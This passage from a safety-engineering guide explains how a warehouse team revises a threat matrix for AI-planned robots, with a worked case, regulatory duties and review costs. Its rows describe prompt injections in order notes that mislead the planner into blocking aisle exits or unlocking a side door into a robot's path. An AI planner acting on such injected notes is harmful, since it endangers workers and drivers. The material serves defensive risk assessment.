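At 2 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 metres. If a heavier load halves the deceleration, the distance becomes 2.4 metres. Eleven of the 15 rows list the onboard brake as a safeguard, so a purchasing decision that leads to heavier loads could weaken the safeguards in all 11 rows at once.

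### Rescoring, splitting, adding and retiring

The team should rescore a row when the attack takes the same path but one of the values has changed. If novices begin corrupting software updates, the team changes W13's cyber knowledge from high to low and leaves the rest of the row as it is.

A row needs splitting when the same safeguard no longer works against every threat in it. Row W15 covers maintenance requests that contain either a false report or a prompt injection. The rule that no request can reopen an aisle to robots currently blocks both. If the team replaced that rule with a filter for prompt injections, the filter would miss an ordinary lie such as "the technician has left", and the two threats would need separate rows.

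The matrix needs a new row for a new entry point, a new unsafe control action, or a combination of existing attacks that no single row describes.

The team should retire a row only when it has evidence that the attack path no longer exists, for instance because the planner can no longer read order notes. Several years without an incident are not enough, since they may only mean that nobody has tried the attack. The team should keep the retired row and record the date it was retired, the reason and the condition that would bring it back.

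A revision should also never reuse a row number for a different row. When MITRE split Defense Evasion, it gave the old identifier, TA0005, to Stealth. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, explains in *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* that stored alerts keep their original labels, so a search for TA0005 can return old alerts about disabled defences along with new ones about hiding. In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, the Defense Evasion tactic also still refers to TA0005. The match happens to remain reasonable because ATLAS defines the tactic as avoiding detection.

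### A planner that can unlock doors

Suppose the warehouse lets its planner unlock a side door for lorry drivers who collect orders. The door opens onto a lane that robots use. The permission is new, so the team reopens every row in which the planner is misled, including W5, the prompt injection in an order note.

A note could still make robots block an exit, so the team keeps row W5. But the same note could now also open a door, and the controls that keep exits clear would not prevent that. The team therefore puts that threat in a new row, W16.

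| Field | W5, before the change | W16, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Order notes containing a prompt injection | Order notes containing a prompt injection or an ordinary request to unlock the door |
| Controller misled | Planner | Planner |
| Physical effect | Robots park in a row and block the way out of an aisle | Somebody comes through the side door into a robot's path |
| Attacker knowledge needed | Low / medium | Low / low |
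| Existing safeguard | None | Onboard brake, which may not have room to work |
| Confidence | Low | Medium |
| Capability assumption | The attacker has to work out how to make robots block an exit | The attacker only has to name the door |
| Evidence that would overturn it | A novice's note blocks an exit in a trial | The lock ignores requests that come from order notes |
| Next review | May 2027 | Before the permission takes effect |
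| Owner | Warehouse manager | Site security manager |

Only the misled controller is the same. The attacker needs less knowledge because "driver arriving at two, please unlock the side door" is a normal thing for a customer to write, so an honest customer could also cause the accident. Confidence rises to medium because the supplier has now confirmed that the planner reads order notes, though nobody has tested whether a note can cause the door to unlock.

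The brake needs 1.4 metres to stop a robot, and a driver who steps through the door may be only one metre from a passing one. The new safeguard therefore has to act before the door opens. An interlock would do this without relying on the planner's map. It is a circuit that keeps the door locked until sensors in the lane show that every robot there has stopped. The planner could then request that the door be unlocked but could not unlock it itself.

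The interlock wouldn't stop a burglar, and it would make the false signs in W6 and W7 easy to put up. So the supervisor should check the driver on a camera and approve each request. She has time to do this properly because there are perhaps a dozen collections a shift, compared with the 480 aisle openings considered earlier. She should give her approval before the robots stop, or anyone who can write an order note could halt the lane all day.

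Under the rule for signs, an unverified message may only make the system more cautious. This rule is harder to apply to doors, because locking a door keeps intruders out but can also trap people in a fire. The side door therefore needs a mechanical bar that always opens it from inside.

The team could consult D3FEND for other ideas. It is a catalogue of defences that MITRE (2025) extended to industrial controllers, sensors and actuators. Once the interlock is in place, the safeguard field changes again, and confidence returns to low until the team has tried to open the door with a robot in the lane.

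### Official guidance and European law

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and other agencies issued non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology. They recommend testing AI before it affects a live process, monitoring it afterwards, and keeping a way to fail safely or return to manual operation. They also say that people remain responsible for safety. A matrix with owners and review dates is a practical way to follow this advice, although the agencies don't prescribe the format used here.

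Three EU laws are binding, and most of their duties fall on manufacturers.

| Law | Duty most relevant to revision | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | Safety-related control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard | From 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) | Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, update the assessment as appropriate and handle vulnerabilities throughout its support period | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
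| AI Act (2024/1689) | Providers of high-risk AI must review and update their risk management throughout the system's life | For AI safety components in products such as machinery, 2 August 2027 in the Act as adopted |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the last of these dates, to August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should therefore plan from the current consolidated text of the AI Act.

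The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act is the most immediate. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The warehouse doesn't have this duty as a user of robots, but it can ask its supplier to notify it at the same time. Manufacturers must normally support a product for at least five years, but industrial equipment often stays in service far longer. Once support for a robot ends, the team may have to find flaws itself.

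The warehouse could take on a manufacturer's duties without meaning to. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine counts as the manufacturer of the modified part, or of the whole machine if the change affects all of it. Broadly, a modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a danger, and it requires new protective measures. Purely digital changes can count. Giving the planner control of a door onto a robot lane might qualify, so the warehouse should ask the supplier and a lawyer first.

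The AI Act is another reason to prefer the interlock. If the planner alone determined when the door was safe to open, it might count as a safety component and fall under the rules for high-risk AI. If a separate circuit does this instead, the case for treating the planner as a safety component is much weaker.

### What frequent revision costs

Every change to a matrix makes it harder to compare with earlier versions. Suppose a company can detect 40 of the 83 industrial techniques in version 18, or 48%, including all nine that MITRE later turned into sub-techniques. In version 19 those nine sit under five techniques, so the company detects 36 of 79, or 46%. A manager would see a decline even though the defences had not changed. To avoid this, the company should score its existing defences once against each version and record the difference.

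Somebody also has to do the relabelling. Elastic updated the detection rules it supplies, but customers had to remap their own by hand. For each rule under the old Defense Evasion tactic, they had to decide whether it concerned attackers hiding themselves or breaking a defence.

If three people spend half an hour on each of 16 rows, a full review takes 24 person-hours, and monthly reviews take 288 a year. Two full reviews a year, plus ten smaller ones in which a change reopens four rows, take 108 (48 + 60). Because a change prompts each smaller review, the reviewers also have something to discuss. By the eighth monthly meeting about an unchanged row, reviewers, like tired operators, will probably approve whatever is on the screen.

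The most serious objection to revising the matrix frequently is that it can disrupt the certification of equipment. An assessor approves a specific brake with specific software, and changing either can mean repeating tests and paperwork. If revisions add a new brake requirement every month, the supplier may never finish a certified version, or may stop taking the requests seriously. A half-tested brake update could also be more dangerous than the attack it was meant to stop.

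The team can avoid much of this by changing the parts around the certified one. Removing the planner's permission to alter brake settings protects the brake without changing it, and the team can do it the same day. Requests that need a new brake can go to the supplier in a batch once or twice a year. However, if a flaw could injure somebody before the next batch and no change outside the brake can contain it, the robots should stop, or run slowly enough for the existing brake to stop them safely, until the supplier has a tested fix.
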